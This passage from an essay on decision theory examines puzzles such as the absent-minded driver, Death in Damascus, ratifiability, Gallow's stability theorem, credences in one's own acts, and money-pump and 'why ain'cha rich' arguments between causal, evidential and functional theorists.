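She should press C. Suppose we treat "I am the original" as an event, and "I get vaccine A" and "I get vaccine B" as outcomes. Buttons B and C differ only in what she gets if she is the original, and she prefers C. So, if she gets vaccine B as the copy, she would rather have A than B as the original. By independence, she should also prefer A to B as the original if she gets A as the copy. But then the original and the copy would both get A, which is worse than each getting a different vaccine.

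Some commenters proposed treating each location as a separate state of the world and calculating as usual. Dai replied that the same world contains both copies, and their decisions interact. Another commenter turned the example into a game for two strangers. Each presses a button for "1", "2" or "my room number" without knowing which room they are in, and each gets $100 if their numbers differ. The commenter thought the solution was obvious and saw no paradox. Dai agreed, but observed that finding the solution doesn't require the probability of being in a particular room.

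The most effective objection came years later, when a commenter pointed out that pressing C guarantees one of each vaccine. It therefore isn't a gamble between the results of pressing A and pressing B, which are "we both get vaccine A" and "we both get vaccine B". If the outcomes include what happens to both people, the agent's preference is consistent with independence. Dai tentatively accepted this for an evidential theorist, who takes her own choice as evidence of what the other will do. But Dai had written the post assuming causal decision theory, under which C seems to offer just an even chance of each vaccine for oneself. Dai concluded that this part of the argument may count against causal decision theory more than against independence.

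Dai thought that the other part, about physical interaction, might still work. A commenter had given an example in which an agent enters a room twice, with her memory erased in between, and presses X or Y each time. X pays $100 with probability p. Y pays $150 with probability p, but only if it hasn't paid already. Without a way to randomise, she must press the same button both times, so her expected winnings are 200p for X and 150(2p − p²) for Y. Y is better when p is below 2/3, and X when p is above it.

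This doesn't violate independence, though it appears to, if we compare the two policies as lotteries over her total winnings. Independence requires someone who prefers $150 to $100 to prefer a chance of $150 to the same chance of $100. Pressing Y doesn't give her the same chance, because the prize may already be gone.

In both examples, the mistake is to treat a location as a state. Exactly one state in a partition is true, but the original and the copy both exist, and the agent enters the room both times. Dai's argument therefore shows that an agent can't always divide her problem by where she might be, evaluate her act at each location, and add up the results, but it doesn't refute independence as a condition on lotteries over complete histories.

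### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known problem of this kind in 1997. A driver on her way home will pass two exits that look the same to her, and when she reaches one she can't remember whether she has already passed another. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If she continues with probability p at each exit, her expected utility is

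4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The best value of p is 2/3, which gives her 4/3.

Now suppose that she has adopted this policy and reaches an exit. She always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so it seems reasonable for her to have a credence of 0.6 that this is the first. If she keeps that credence and chooses p again for both exits, her expected utility is

0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p),

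which is highest when p is 1/3. She seems to have a reason to abandon her policy, although she has learned nothing that she didn't expect to learn.

Savage's theory can handle this problem if we read his "acts" as policies. "I am at the first exit" and "I am at the second exit" can't be the states, because she reaches both exits whenever she continues at the first. But suppose each exit has a spinning pointer, and she continues if it lands in a certain part of the dial. The results of the two spins can serve as states. Each policy is then a function from states to outcomes, and Savage's formula gives an expected utility of 4p − 3p², which is greatest at p = 2/3. The calculation uses no credence about which exit she has reached.

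Reading acts as policies isn't the only way to avoid the conflict, though. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in 1997 that a driver at an exit can decide only what to do there. She should hold fixed what she does at the other one. Suppose that she continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit and with probability q at this one. If this is the first exit, her expected utility is 2q, and if it is the second, it is 4 − 3q. The total is

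0.6 × 2q + 0.4 × (4 − 3q) = 1.6,

whatever q is. She therefore has no reason to depart from her policy. The recommendation of 1/3 came from combining a credence about where she is with the supposition that her choice changes what she does at both exits. A causal theorist can keep the credence and drop the supposition, while an updateless functional theorist keeps the supposition and drops the credence.

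## When deciding changes the agent's own probabilities

Savage's theorem gives an agent one credence function, which stays the same while she compares her acts. But if her choice is evidence about the states, making up her mind changes her credences in them. In Newcomb's problem, this doesn't change which act a causal theorist prefers. The more she leans towards one-boxing, the more confident she should be that the million is there, but two-boxing is still worth 1,000 more to her. In other problems, leaning towards one act makes her prefer another.

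### Death in Damascus

The classic example comes from Gibbard and Harper. Death meets a woman in Damascus and tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo. Death chose his destination yesterday by predicting where she would be, and he can't change it. If they are in the same city tomorrow, she dies. Suppose that Death predicts correctly with probability 0.9 whichever city she chooses, and that surviving is worth 1 to her and dying 0.

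| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1 |
| Go to Aleppo | 1 | 0 |

Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Her credence that Death will be there is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. The causal expected utilities are therefore:

- Aleppo: 1 − (0.1 + 0.8p) = 0.9 − 0.8p
- Damascus: 0.1 + 0.8p

If p, her probability of going to Aleppo, is 0.2, then Aleppo is worth 0.74 and Damascus 0.26, so a causal theorist should go to Aleppo. If this persuades her and p rises above 0.5, the advice reverses. At p = 0.8, for example, Aleppo is worth 0.26 and Damascus 0.74, so she should stay in Damascus.

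Her preferences can satisfy all of Savage's axioms whether p is 0.2 or 0.8. The axioms constrain what she prefers at any one time, but they allow her preferences to change with p and don't determine which value of p she should use.

Evidential and functional theorists don't need p. The agent's probability of survival is 0.1 conditional on either act, and also 0.1 for either output of her decision procedure, since Death's prediction varies with the output. Both theorists are therefore indifferent between the cities, and any small cost of travelling would make them stay. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares make Death a perfect predictor, value the agent's life at $1,000 and charge her $1 to flee. Evidential and functional theorists then value staying at 0 and fleeing at −1. A causal theorist who is 90% sure that she will stay values staying at 100 and fleeing at 899.

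Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, calls such decisions self-frustrating. Others are self-reinforcing. Suppose someone must choose which of two embryos to fertilise, and thinks that only the well-being of actual people matters. Either embryo would grow into a person with a good life. Whichever she fertilises, only that person's life will count, so she will have done better than if she had chosen the other. If she expects to fertilise the right-hand embryo, causal theory forbids fertilising the left-hand one, but the prohibition lapses as soon as she breaks it. In Death in Damascus, a permission lapses as soon as the agent uses it, and Gallow thinks that such a permission isn't genuine.

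The philosopher Andy Egan has an example without a predictor. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he strongly wants to live and is confident that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose a world without psychopaths is worth 1 to him, the present world 0, and his own death −9. If r is his credence that he is a psychopath, pressing has a causal expected utility of 1 − 10r. A causal theorist with r = 0.05 should therefore press. But if his credence that he is a psychopath, conditional on pressing, is 0.9, the news value of pressing is −8. *Egan and Agents* reports that in informal polls, philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly agreed with Egan that Paul shouldn't press.

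### Three acts and one ratifiable choice

Jeffrey tried to bring evidential theory closer to causal theory by requiring choices to be ratifiable. An agent should suppose that she has decided on an act and check that it still looks best. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing looks better whichever act she supposes she has decided on, so it is the only ratifiable act. This reasoning assumes that, given her decision, the act itself provides no further evidence. That assumption is false for van Fraassen's prisoners, whose failures to carry out their decisions are correlated.

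In Death in Damascus, neither act is ratifiable. If the agent supposes she has decided on Aleppo, Damascus looks better by 0.9 to 0.1, and vice versa. According to Khan's *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), Gibbard and Harper accepted this as the correct answer.

Armendt discusses a case that Ellery Eells and William Harper devised, in which one act is ratifiable. In it, a very accurate predictor has forecast only whether the agent will choose C.

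| | C predicted | C not predicted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 |

If x is her credence that C was predicted, the causal expected utilities are 1 + 4x for A, 3 − x for B and 2 + 2x for C. B is best when x is below 1/3, C when it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and A when it is above 1/2. But if she supposes she has decided on A, x is close to 0 and B looks better. If she supposes she has decided on C, x is close to 1 and A looks better. B is the only option that still looks best if she supposes she has decided on it.

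Eells and Harper think that B is the right choice and that causal theory is wrong when it recommends A or C. Armendt disagrees, and thinks the agent should choose A if her credences favour A when she comes to choose. Being happy with a choice after making it is pleasant, but Armendt doesn't think it makes the choice correct. An agent who learns something from watching herself deliberate should use it, and causal theory lets her do so. An agent who doesn't learn it has different information, so her choosing differently is no objection to the theory.

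An evidential theorist has another objection to B, which is that people who insist on ratifiable acts get 3 in this problem, 1 less than people who take C. With a nearly perfect predictor, the news values are about 1 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so she chooses C, as does a functional theorist.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Brian Skyrms proposed a model of how an agent's credences change while she deliberates. As Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, describes it, her credences in her acts are evidence about the states, her credences in the states determine the expected utilities, and these in turn are evidence about how she will choose. In Death in Damascus, she raises p at a rate proportional to Aleppo's lead over Damascus:

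dp/dt ∝ (0.9 − 0.8p) − (0.1 + 0.8p) = 0.8 − 1.6p.

The rate is positive when p is below 0.5 and negative when p is above 0.5, so she ends up at 0.5 wherever she starts. In the version with a perfect predictor and a $1 fare, she ends up with a credence of 0.5005 in staying and 0.4995 in fleeing.

Joyce uses this model to defend causal theory. He thinks an agent should act only on credences that take account of all the information freely available to her, including what she learns from her own calculations. The verdict at p = 0.2 is therefore premature. This answers the objection that the theory's advice keeps changing, but it relies on a requirement about information that isn't one of the axioms.

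Once she reaches equilibrium, both acts have the same causal expected utility, so it is less clear what she should do. According to Levinstein and Soares, Joyce permits either act, while Frank Arntzenius holds that causal theory tells her only what to believe at that point. They object to Arntzenius's view because a decision theory ought to guide action, and to Joyce's because it allows her to pay $1 to flee to a city where she is certain to die. In equilibrium she values each act at $499.50, although she knows that she will get nothing if she stays and lose $1 if she flees.

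In the three-act problem, the agent's final credences depend on her initial ones. Suppose the predictor is perfect and she repeatedly shifts a little credence to whichever act looks best. If her credence in C starts below 1/3, B looks best and she becomes certain of B. If it starts above 1/3, it moves towards 1/2, because C looks best when her credence in C is below 1/2 and A looks best when it is above 1/2. She ends up divided equally between A and C. At that point A and C are each worth 3, and B is worth 2.5. This supports Armendt's claim that not every plausible form of deliberation leads to B.

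Levinstein and Soares think a case from Arif Ahmed is much harder for causal theorists. Fleeing is now free, and the agent can pay $1 for a truly random coin that will choose the city for her. Death can predict whether she buys the coin but not how it will land. Without the coin she is certain to die, and with it she has an even chance of surviving. But the causal expected utilities of staying and fleeing add up to 1,000, so one of them is always worth at least 500. Buying the coin is worth 499, so a causal theorist never buys it, though evidential and functional theorists do.

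Neither staying nor fleeing dominates buying the coin, so the causal theorist can't defend her refusal the way she defends two-boxing. She has to say that the coin wouldn't improve her chances given where Death probably is, even though she is certain to die without it. Her position is stronger in a case Levinstein and Soares add, where the agent can also climb Mount Olympus for $1,001. If Death finds the agent there, she gets to talk to the gods, which makes dying on Olympus worth 500 after the cost of the climb.

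| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus | Death on Olympus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Olympus | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Evidential and functional theorists climb the mountain, because Death is certain to be wherever they go. For a causal theorist, both cities dominate the mountain. Levinstein and Soares count this against causal decision theory, but a causal theorist can reject the climb for the same reason she rejects one-boxing.

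In Huttegger's version of the tickle defence, the correlation between acts and states fades as the agent deliberates. In Newcomb's problem, she always ends up taking both boxes. Khan shows that this doesn't carry over to Death in Damascus with a penalty for fleeing, where the result depends on exactly how the correlation fades. Evidential theorists need further, questionable assumptions to agree with Joyce in that case.

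### Gallow's theorem

Other philosophers want to change causal theory so that its advice no longer depends on what the agent expects to do. Gallow calls a theory stable if it can rank the acts using only the value of each act in each state and the agent's credence in each state conditional on each act. Evidential theory is stable, and so is a theory on which an act is rational if at least one equilibrium gives it positive credence. In Eells and Harper's problem, that theory allows all three acts, since certainty of B is one equilibrium and credence split evenly between A and C is another.

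Gallow proves that no plausible stable theory satisfies a causal version of the sure-thing principle. Suppose that the agent's choice has no effect on whether E is true, and that A and B are equally rational if E is false. The principle then requires A to be at least as rational as B if and only if it is at least as rational on the supposition that E is true. The proof uses two further conditions:

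- An act is irrational if its best possible outcome is worse than the worst possible outcome of every other act. Even an evidential theorist accepts this, because it doesn't rule out one-boxing.
- If the agent is neutral about risk, replacing uncertain amounts with known amounts of the same expected value doesn't change the ranking. A stable theory can then use only the expected value of each act on the supposition that she chooses each act.

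Gallow's proof uses a general method for rescaling tables, but two variants of Death in Damascus are enough to produce the conflict. In the first, whatever the agent does, there is a 0.2 chance that Death stays at home and a plague kills everyone in Damascus. Otherwise Death predicts her choice perfectly.

| | Plague | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Aleppo | 1 | 0 | 1 |
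| Value of Damascus | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Credence given that she goes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Credence given that she stays | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |

If there is a plague, only going to Aleppo is rational. If there is no plague, the two cities are in the same position, so a stable theory must treat going to either as equally rational. By the sure-thing principle, going to Aleppo is more rational overall.

In the other variant, Death always predicts correctly, but if he foresaw that she would go to Aleppo, there is a 0.4 chance that he arranged yesterday for her to survive with an injury wherever she goes. This outcome is worth 0.5.

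| | Injury | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of Aleppo | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Value of Damascus | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Credence given that she goes | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Credence given that she stays | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two acts have the same outcome if Death was merciful, and if he wasn't, the cities are again in the same position. By the sure-thing principle, the acts are equally rational.

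Now compare the expected values, which are the same in both variants.

| | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing that she goes | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Supposing that she stays | 1 | 0 |

The condition about risk requires a stable theory to rank the acts the same way in both variants. But the sure-thing principle ranks Aleppo higher in the plague variant and ranks the cities equally in the injury variant.

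Ordinary causal theory avoids the contradiction because its verdict depends on p, and no single value of p ties the cities in both cases. If there is no plague, they are tied only if p is 0.5. If there is no injury, they are tied only if p was 0.625 before she ruled the injury out, because ruling it out makes her less confident that she will go. An evidential theorist violates the principle in the injury variant. She prefers Aleppo, 0.2 to 0, because going there is evidence that Death was merciful.

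Weakening the principle doesn't help much. A weaker version applies only when A and B have exactly the same outcome whenever E is false. Gallow shows that it still conflicts with stability if the agent may delete acts whose best outcome is worse than every other act's worst. Suppose a prize worth 1 is in box A, B or C, with these credences:

| | Prize in A | Prize in B | Prize in C |
|---|---|---|---|
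| Given that she takes A | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |
| Given that she takes B | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Given that she takes C | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |

The pattern treats the boxes alike, so all three are equally rational. If the prize is in C, then A and B both yield nothing. By the weaker principle, A and B must be equally rational on the supposition that the prize isn't in C. On that supposition, C is worth nothing. If she takes A, B or C, then A is worth 2/5, 1/3 or 3/4 respectively, and B is worth 3/5, 2/3 or 1/4. If we replace these expected values with known amounts and delete C, along with the possibility that she takes it, A yields at most 2/5 and B at least 3/5, so B is more rational than A.

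In ordinary causal theory, such deletions can change what an agent should choose. In another of Gallow's examples, door P always has $100 behind it, and choosing door X always loses $100. Door Q has $101 behind it if a perfect predictor foresaw that the agent would choose X, and nothing otherwise. According to causal theory, the agent should choose Q if her credence that she will choose X is above 100/101. If we removed X, she should choose P.

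So a causal theorist can keep the sure-thing principle and accept instability, as Armendt does, or give up the principle to get stability. Joyce's and Skyrms's theories don't count as stable, because their advice depends on the agent's initial credences in her acts, but Gallow notes that they also violate the principle. One could instead reject the condition about risk, arguing that the plague would strike whatever the agent did, while the injury depends on what Death foresaw. But ordinary causal theory also ignores this difference once p is given, since it values Aleppo at 1 − 0.8p and Damascus at 0.8p in both variants.

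One can reject Gallow's principle and still accept Savage's P2. P2 concerns a single ranking, with the agent's credences held fixed, whereas Gallow's principle compares a theory's advice before and after the agent supposes something, and supposing it may also change what she expects to do.

### Bets on one's own acts

The causal calculations all depended on the agent's credence in her own act. Decision theorists usually measure a credence by the bets the agent would accept, but this doesn't work for acts she is choosing between. Suppose a diner is 30% confident that she will order red wine, and prefers white by an amount worth $5 to her. Someone offers her a bet that costs $60 and pays $100 if she orders red. If the price she would pay measured her credence, she would refuse. But the bet gives her a new reason to order red, so she can buy it, order red and end up $35 better off.

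Wolfgang Spohn concluded that an agent has no credences in the acts she is choosing between. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs Spohn's argument with an example. Suppose a bet on an act is worth taking only if winning it nets more than 4. A bet that costs 10 and pays 15 is then attractive, but one that costs 4 and pays 6 is not, even though both have the same ratio of price to prize, which is supposed to measure her credence in the act. Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes the agent is certain to perform the act if she bets on it. If she had doubts, she might refuse the bet even when the gain was large enough.

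Isaac Levi has a more elaborate argument, which he restates in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). Suppose an agent prefers a to b and can also bet on a. She has four options, because she can take or refuse the bet with either act. Taking the bet and doing a is at least as good as any other combination as long as the price is no higher than the prize, so she should be willing to pay up to the full prize. If this price measures her credence, she is certain that she will do a. Levi holds that an act is available to an agent only if she regards it as a serious possibility, so b isn't available. She could then choose only rational acts, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi prohibits credences in one's own options.

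Rabinowicz objects that an agent may be willing to do a and bet on it without being willing to make the bet by itself. A motorist behind a slow car may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate if he might fail to change lanes. Levi answers that the agent controls both the act and the bet, so she has no reason to doubt that she will do a. If she considers the bet by itself, she is no longer deliberating about a.

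This seems a good defence of Levi's claim about betting, but it doesn't show that she has no credence. Rabinowicz concludes that an agent's bets may not reflect her credences, and describes an arrangement that would avoid the new incentive. The agent agrees to either buy or sell a bet at a stated price, without any idea which the other party will require. If her credence in ordering red is 0.3 and the prize is $100, then at a price of $40 she expects to lose $10 by buying, and at a price of $20 she expects to lose $10 by selling. An agent who wants to avoid an expected loss in either case will agree only to a price of $30. Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely so uncertain about what the other party will require, so this isn't a practical way to measure credences.

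### Must a deliberating agent have no such credences?

Spohn also argues, without relying on betting, that an agent has no use for credences in her own acts, because she chooses the act she likes best however probable it is. Levi grants that she could have such credences, but calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation. Rabinowicz replies that they would do no harm, and that she could use them to identify options that don't deserve much thought. Credences in acts also explain why an agent in Death in Damascus keeps changing her mind.

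Joyce adds that Levi relies on a faulty model of how to measure belief, and that beliefs about one's acts are essential to being a free agent. The causal formula doesn't contain p, but in Death in Damascus the agent can't have a credence about where Death is without committing to a value of p.

In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek argues that Levi and Spohn's view has implausible consequences. A diner may be 50% confident in the afternoon that she will order red wine. On their view, this credence would disappear when she starts to deliberate and come back when she has decided, although she learned nothing to justify losing it. She also couldn't compare how likely she is to choose each option, though she can surely judge while deliberating that she is more likely to order red wine than a glass of petrol. Credences about other events would disappear too. If Hájek believes that his wife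 will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, then while he is choosing between Iraq and Italy, he can't have a credence that she will worry.

Katia Vavova replied in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) that Hájek overlooks the best version of the view and the puzzle behind it. A case in *Prediction and Decision* (2026) suggests what the puzzle might be. Neuroscientists who control your thoughts through a brain implant tell you that they will make you take a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them. You predict that you will walk, but you haven't decided to. Deciding also gives you a view of your future, but one based on your reasons for acting rather than on evidence about what is likely. The case shows that deciding is different from predicting, but it leaves open whether an agent can do both.

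If Hájek and the others are right, Savage's theorem can't describe everything an agent believes. Elliott, in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that the theorem assigns credences only to sets of states. "I go to Aleppo" isn't such a set, because the agent might go or stay in any of the states. The same is true of many outcomes, such as "I eat dinner tomorrow". Elliott thinks people obviously have credences in such propositions. Jeffrey's theory allows such credences, but its axioms don't determine which credences the agent should have about her own acts when she chooses.

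If Levi and Spohn are right, Savage's omission of act credences is an advantage, and the Jeffrey–Bolker axioms require too much. Rabinowicz suggests weakening those axioms to allow gaps in an agent's credences. An evidential theorist with no credence in one-boxing could still have a credence of 0.9 in the million given that she one-boxes, and 0.1 given that she two-boxes. But to keep the gap, she could not also have a credence of 0.9 in one-boxing given that the million is there, and 0.1 given that it isn't, because the laws of probability would then imply a credence of 0.5 in one-boxing.

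A causal theorist would lose more under the prohibition, which Levi and Spohn both extend to anything that depends probabilistically on the agent's present options. In Newcomb's problem, she would then have no credence about whether the million is in the box, so Savage's theorem couldn't apply to her if the forecasts are the states. She could still take both boxes because doing so dominates taking one. In Death in Damascus, neither act dominates, and without a credence about where Death will be, she couldn't calculate the causal expected utility of going to Aleppo or of staying in Damascus.

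## Whether exploitation, planning and free information decide the dispute

Philosophers and economists often defend the axioms by arguing that people who violate them accept trades that lose them money, abandon their own plans, or pay not to learn things. Similar problems might also distinguish between theories that satisfy the axioms, for instance if only causal theorists lost money. But each of these arguments relies on a premise about how acts relate to states, so it has no force against a theorist who already rejects that premise.

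### Pumping money out of Allais choosers

In the Allais choices, many people prefer C, which pays $5 million on tickets 90–99, to D, which pays $1 million on tickets 90–100. Suppose someone with this preference would also choose a sure $1 million over a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She owns D and pays a trader $1 to swap it for C. The trader then draws a ticket and tells her only whether it is one of the last eleven. If it isn't, neither C nor D pays, and she has lost a dollar. If it is, she now has a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and she pays another dollar to swap it for a sure $1 million. Either way, she has paid to end up with what D would have given her. Decision theorists call this a money pump.

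She could escape by foreseeing that she will reverse the first swap and refusing it. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, describes a decision tree in which foresight doesn't help. A coin toss determines which Allais choice she faces. On heads she chooses between A and the sure million B, and on tails between C and D. B and C each come with a deduction too small to change her mind, say $1, so she takes B on heads and C on tails.

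| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | $0 | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on heads, C on tails | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | $1 |
| A on heads, D on tails | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.45 | none |

The two plans give the same chances of the same prizes, but hers always costs a dollar more.

Gustafsson assumes that a small enough deduction doesn't reverse a preference, and that a prospect is better if it offers the same chances of better prizes. He also assumes that an agent never follows a plan if, at the start or any later point, she prefers the prospect of another available plan. Finally, he assumes that preferences are irrational if some possible situation forces the person who has them to break these rules. Someone with Allais preferences could reject the assumption about plans by resolving on A and D before the toss and keeping her resolution. Gustafsson also grants that the versions of independence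 strong enough to yield expected utility need notably stronger assumptions.

The probabilities of the coin and the tickets don't depend on what the agent plans, so evidential, causal and functional decision theorists all assign the same prospects here and avoid the loss. Exploiting any of these theorists requires a predictor.

### An offer to causal decision theorists

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe such an offer. Two boxes are for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that he predicted she wouldn't buy. His predictions are right with probability 0.75, and both of them know this.

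Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's credences that he predicted she would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Her credence that there is money in box 1 is p₀ + p₂, and for box 2 it is p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more. The causal expected utility of buying that box is at least

0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.50,

so a causal theorist buys it. But the box she buys contains money only if the seller was wrong, so her average result is

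0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25.

Evidential and functional theorists decline to buy. A causal theorist can object that the second calculation uses credences conditional on buying, which she rejects as a guide to choice. She can add that someone who is sure to decline should be at least 75% confident that both boxes are full, and so is passing up an expected profit of at least $1.25.

Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add another offer. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. A causal buyer knows that she will buy a box on Tuesday if she can. On Monday she treats that purchase like any other future event, so she expects it to lose her 25 cents. She pays the 20 cents, although refusing both offers would have cost her nothing. The two offers form a Dutch book, a set of deals that together guarantee a loss.

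This version is much harder for a causal theorist to dismiss, because she reaches both decisions by her own calculations. Defenders of her theory have several replies.

One objection is that a causal theorist would be unpredictable, but the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If he is right 51% of the time, he can put $2.02 instead of $3 in each box he fills. The buyer then expects to gain at least a cent but loses about a cent on average. People are more predictable than that in rock-paper-scissors. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays the game and had won 61% more rounds than it had lost, out of about 2.2 million. Tossing a coin would make the buyer unpredictable, but ordinary causal theory never strictly prefers this, and a seller who can see her toss it could empty both boxes.

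Another reply is that a rational agent can disagree with her earlier self. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem studies her, a causal theorist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing, but afterwards she takes both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this change because she can no longer influence the prediction. They point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. She can say only that the purchase is her present choice only on Tuesday. That describes how causal theory treats the two days, but it doesn't justify treating them differently.

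Causal theorists could also change their theory, for example by requiring agents to follow whatever policy they would have committed to before their first decision. A buyer who does this refuses Monday's offer, since paying 20 cents is worse than buying nothing, but she still buys a box when there is only one decision. In Newcomb's problem, the new theory might require one-boxing if, before the predictor studied her, the agent had to decide whether to eat a peppermint, but it would require two-boxing without that earlier decision.

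The buyer could instead use two credence functions, one under which box 1 is probably empty and another under which box 2 is probably empty, and judge each act by whichever gives it the lower expected utility. She would then buy neither box. She would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is better under every credence function. But this rule violates the independence axiom. So although exploitation arguments are usually used to defend the axioms, this one can give a causal theorist a reason to abandon independence.

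### Blackmailing an evidential decision theorist

Evidential theorists can lose money too. In a case from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an artificial agent that trades shares assigns a credence of 0.4% to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher known for honesty has read the agent's source code and finds out whether there is a scandal. She sends the agent a message demanding, say, $100 million and explaining her rule for sending it. She sends it only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the agent will pay, or if there is a scandal and she predicts that it won't.

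Once the message arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is evidence that there is one. An evidential agent prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays.

| Policy | No scandal (0.996) | Scandal (0.004) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | $100 million | $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $150 million | $0.6 million |

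Paying never prevents a scandal. It only gives the researcher a reason to write when there isn't one. Causal and functional agents refuse.

Among agents who get the message, those who pay lose less than those who refuse, as an evidential theorist can point out. But before the message arrives, she would herself pay to be bound to refuse. This conflict comes from combining evidential supposition with updating, since an evidential theorist who chose her policy in advance would refuse without being bound. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge several such inconsistencies in evidential theory. They also cite a case of Conitzer's based on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which an agent wakes once or twice, depending on a coin toss, and can't remember any earlier waking.

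### "Why ain'cha rich?"

In 1981 David Lewis reported that one-boxers commonly taunted two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" The taunt relies on one-boxers' record of ending up richer, and causal decision theorists usually reply that this record is misleading.

Wells develops this answer in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. It is circular to argue that one-boxing is rational because it has the higher expected return and rational people maximise expected return, since "expected return" here just means news value. A better argument is that evidential theorists get richer because they choose more rationally. Wells compares this to a game in which an observer fills the closed box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed players happened to take one box and green-eyed players took both, the blue-eyed players would get much richer because they were given better boxes,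 even though each left $1,000 behind. According to Wells, wealth is a sign of rationality only if everyone has the same opportunities.

He then describes a game that meets this condition. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. The agent may take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has already forecast whether she will pay. The predictor turned a light on if the box held the cheque and he foresaw that she would take it for free, and off if it held the bill and he foresaw that she would pay. Otherwise, he set the light by tossing a coin. The agent may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

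These are the news values, assuming that the predictor is perfect and leaving out the $2,000 fee.

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| Light unseen | −2,000 | 1,000 |

If the light is on and the agent pays for the box, the predictor must have foreseen the payment. He would have turned the light off if the box held the bill, so it must hold the cheque, and she gains $3,000. If she takes it for free, there is a 1/3 chance that it holds the bill. Paying for the box also has the higher news value when the light is off.

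An evidential theorist therefore knows that if she looks, she will pay $3,000 for nothing. She pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A causal theorist looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 on average. A fair coin determines what each of them finds in the box, so neither can attribute a worse result to worse opportunities.

Evidential theorists might say that they lose only because they can't bind themselves in advance. Wells replies that causal theorists can't either, yet do better, so this inability can't explain the difference. It's a good reply, but it works equally well against Wells's own side, because in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Monday offer neither kind of buyer can bind herself and only the causal theorist pays.

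Arif Ahmed has objected that the two agents aren't in the same situation when they decide whether to look, because each expects to use her own theory later. Weatherson (2024) answers in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects to find a million and the two-boxer expects an empty box. He also gives an example that avoids the objection. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and says "Up" or "Down". A demon has predicted the chooser's strategy but can't see the coin. It hears what the chooser says and guesses how the coin landed.

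| Coin, and what the chooser says | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone says "Up" on heads. If the chooser also says "Up" on tails, as predicted, the demon has to guess at random, so "Up" is worth 34 to her on tails. If she says "Down" on tails, as predicted, the demon guesses tails and she gets 44. An evidential theorist therefore says "Down" on tails and averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42 over the whole game. Some causal theorists say "Up" on tails instead. Their theory ranks acts by adding up their values over the possible predictions. It is one of the stable theories that Gallow proved must give up the causal sure-thing principle. Saying "Up" on tails also makes the demon guess at random on heads, so these theorists average (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127.

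Weatherson doesn't conclude that this causal theory is correct. If we replace the 400 with any positive number below 60, the evidential theorist ends up richer. But the two theories differ only in what they recommend after tails, when a prize for heads is irrelevant to both. So the wealth argument shows which theory an agent would have done best to adopt before the game, and that isn't a reason to choose an act under either theory.

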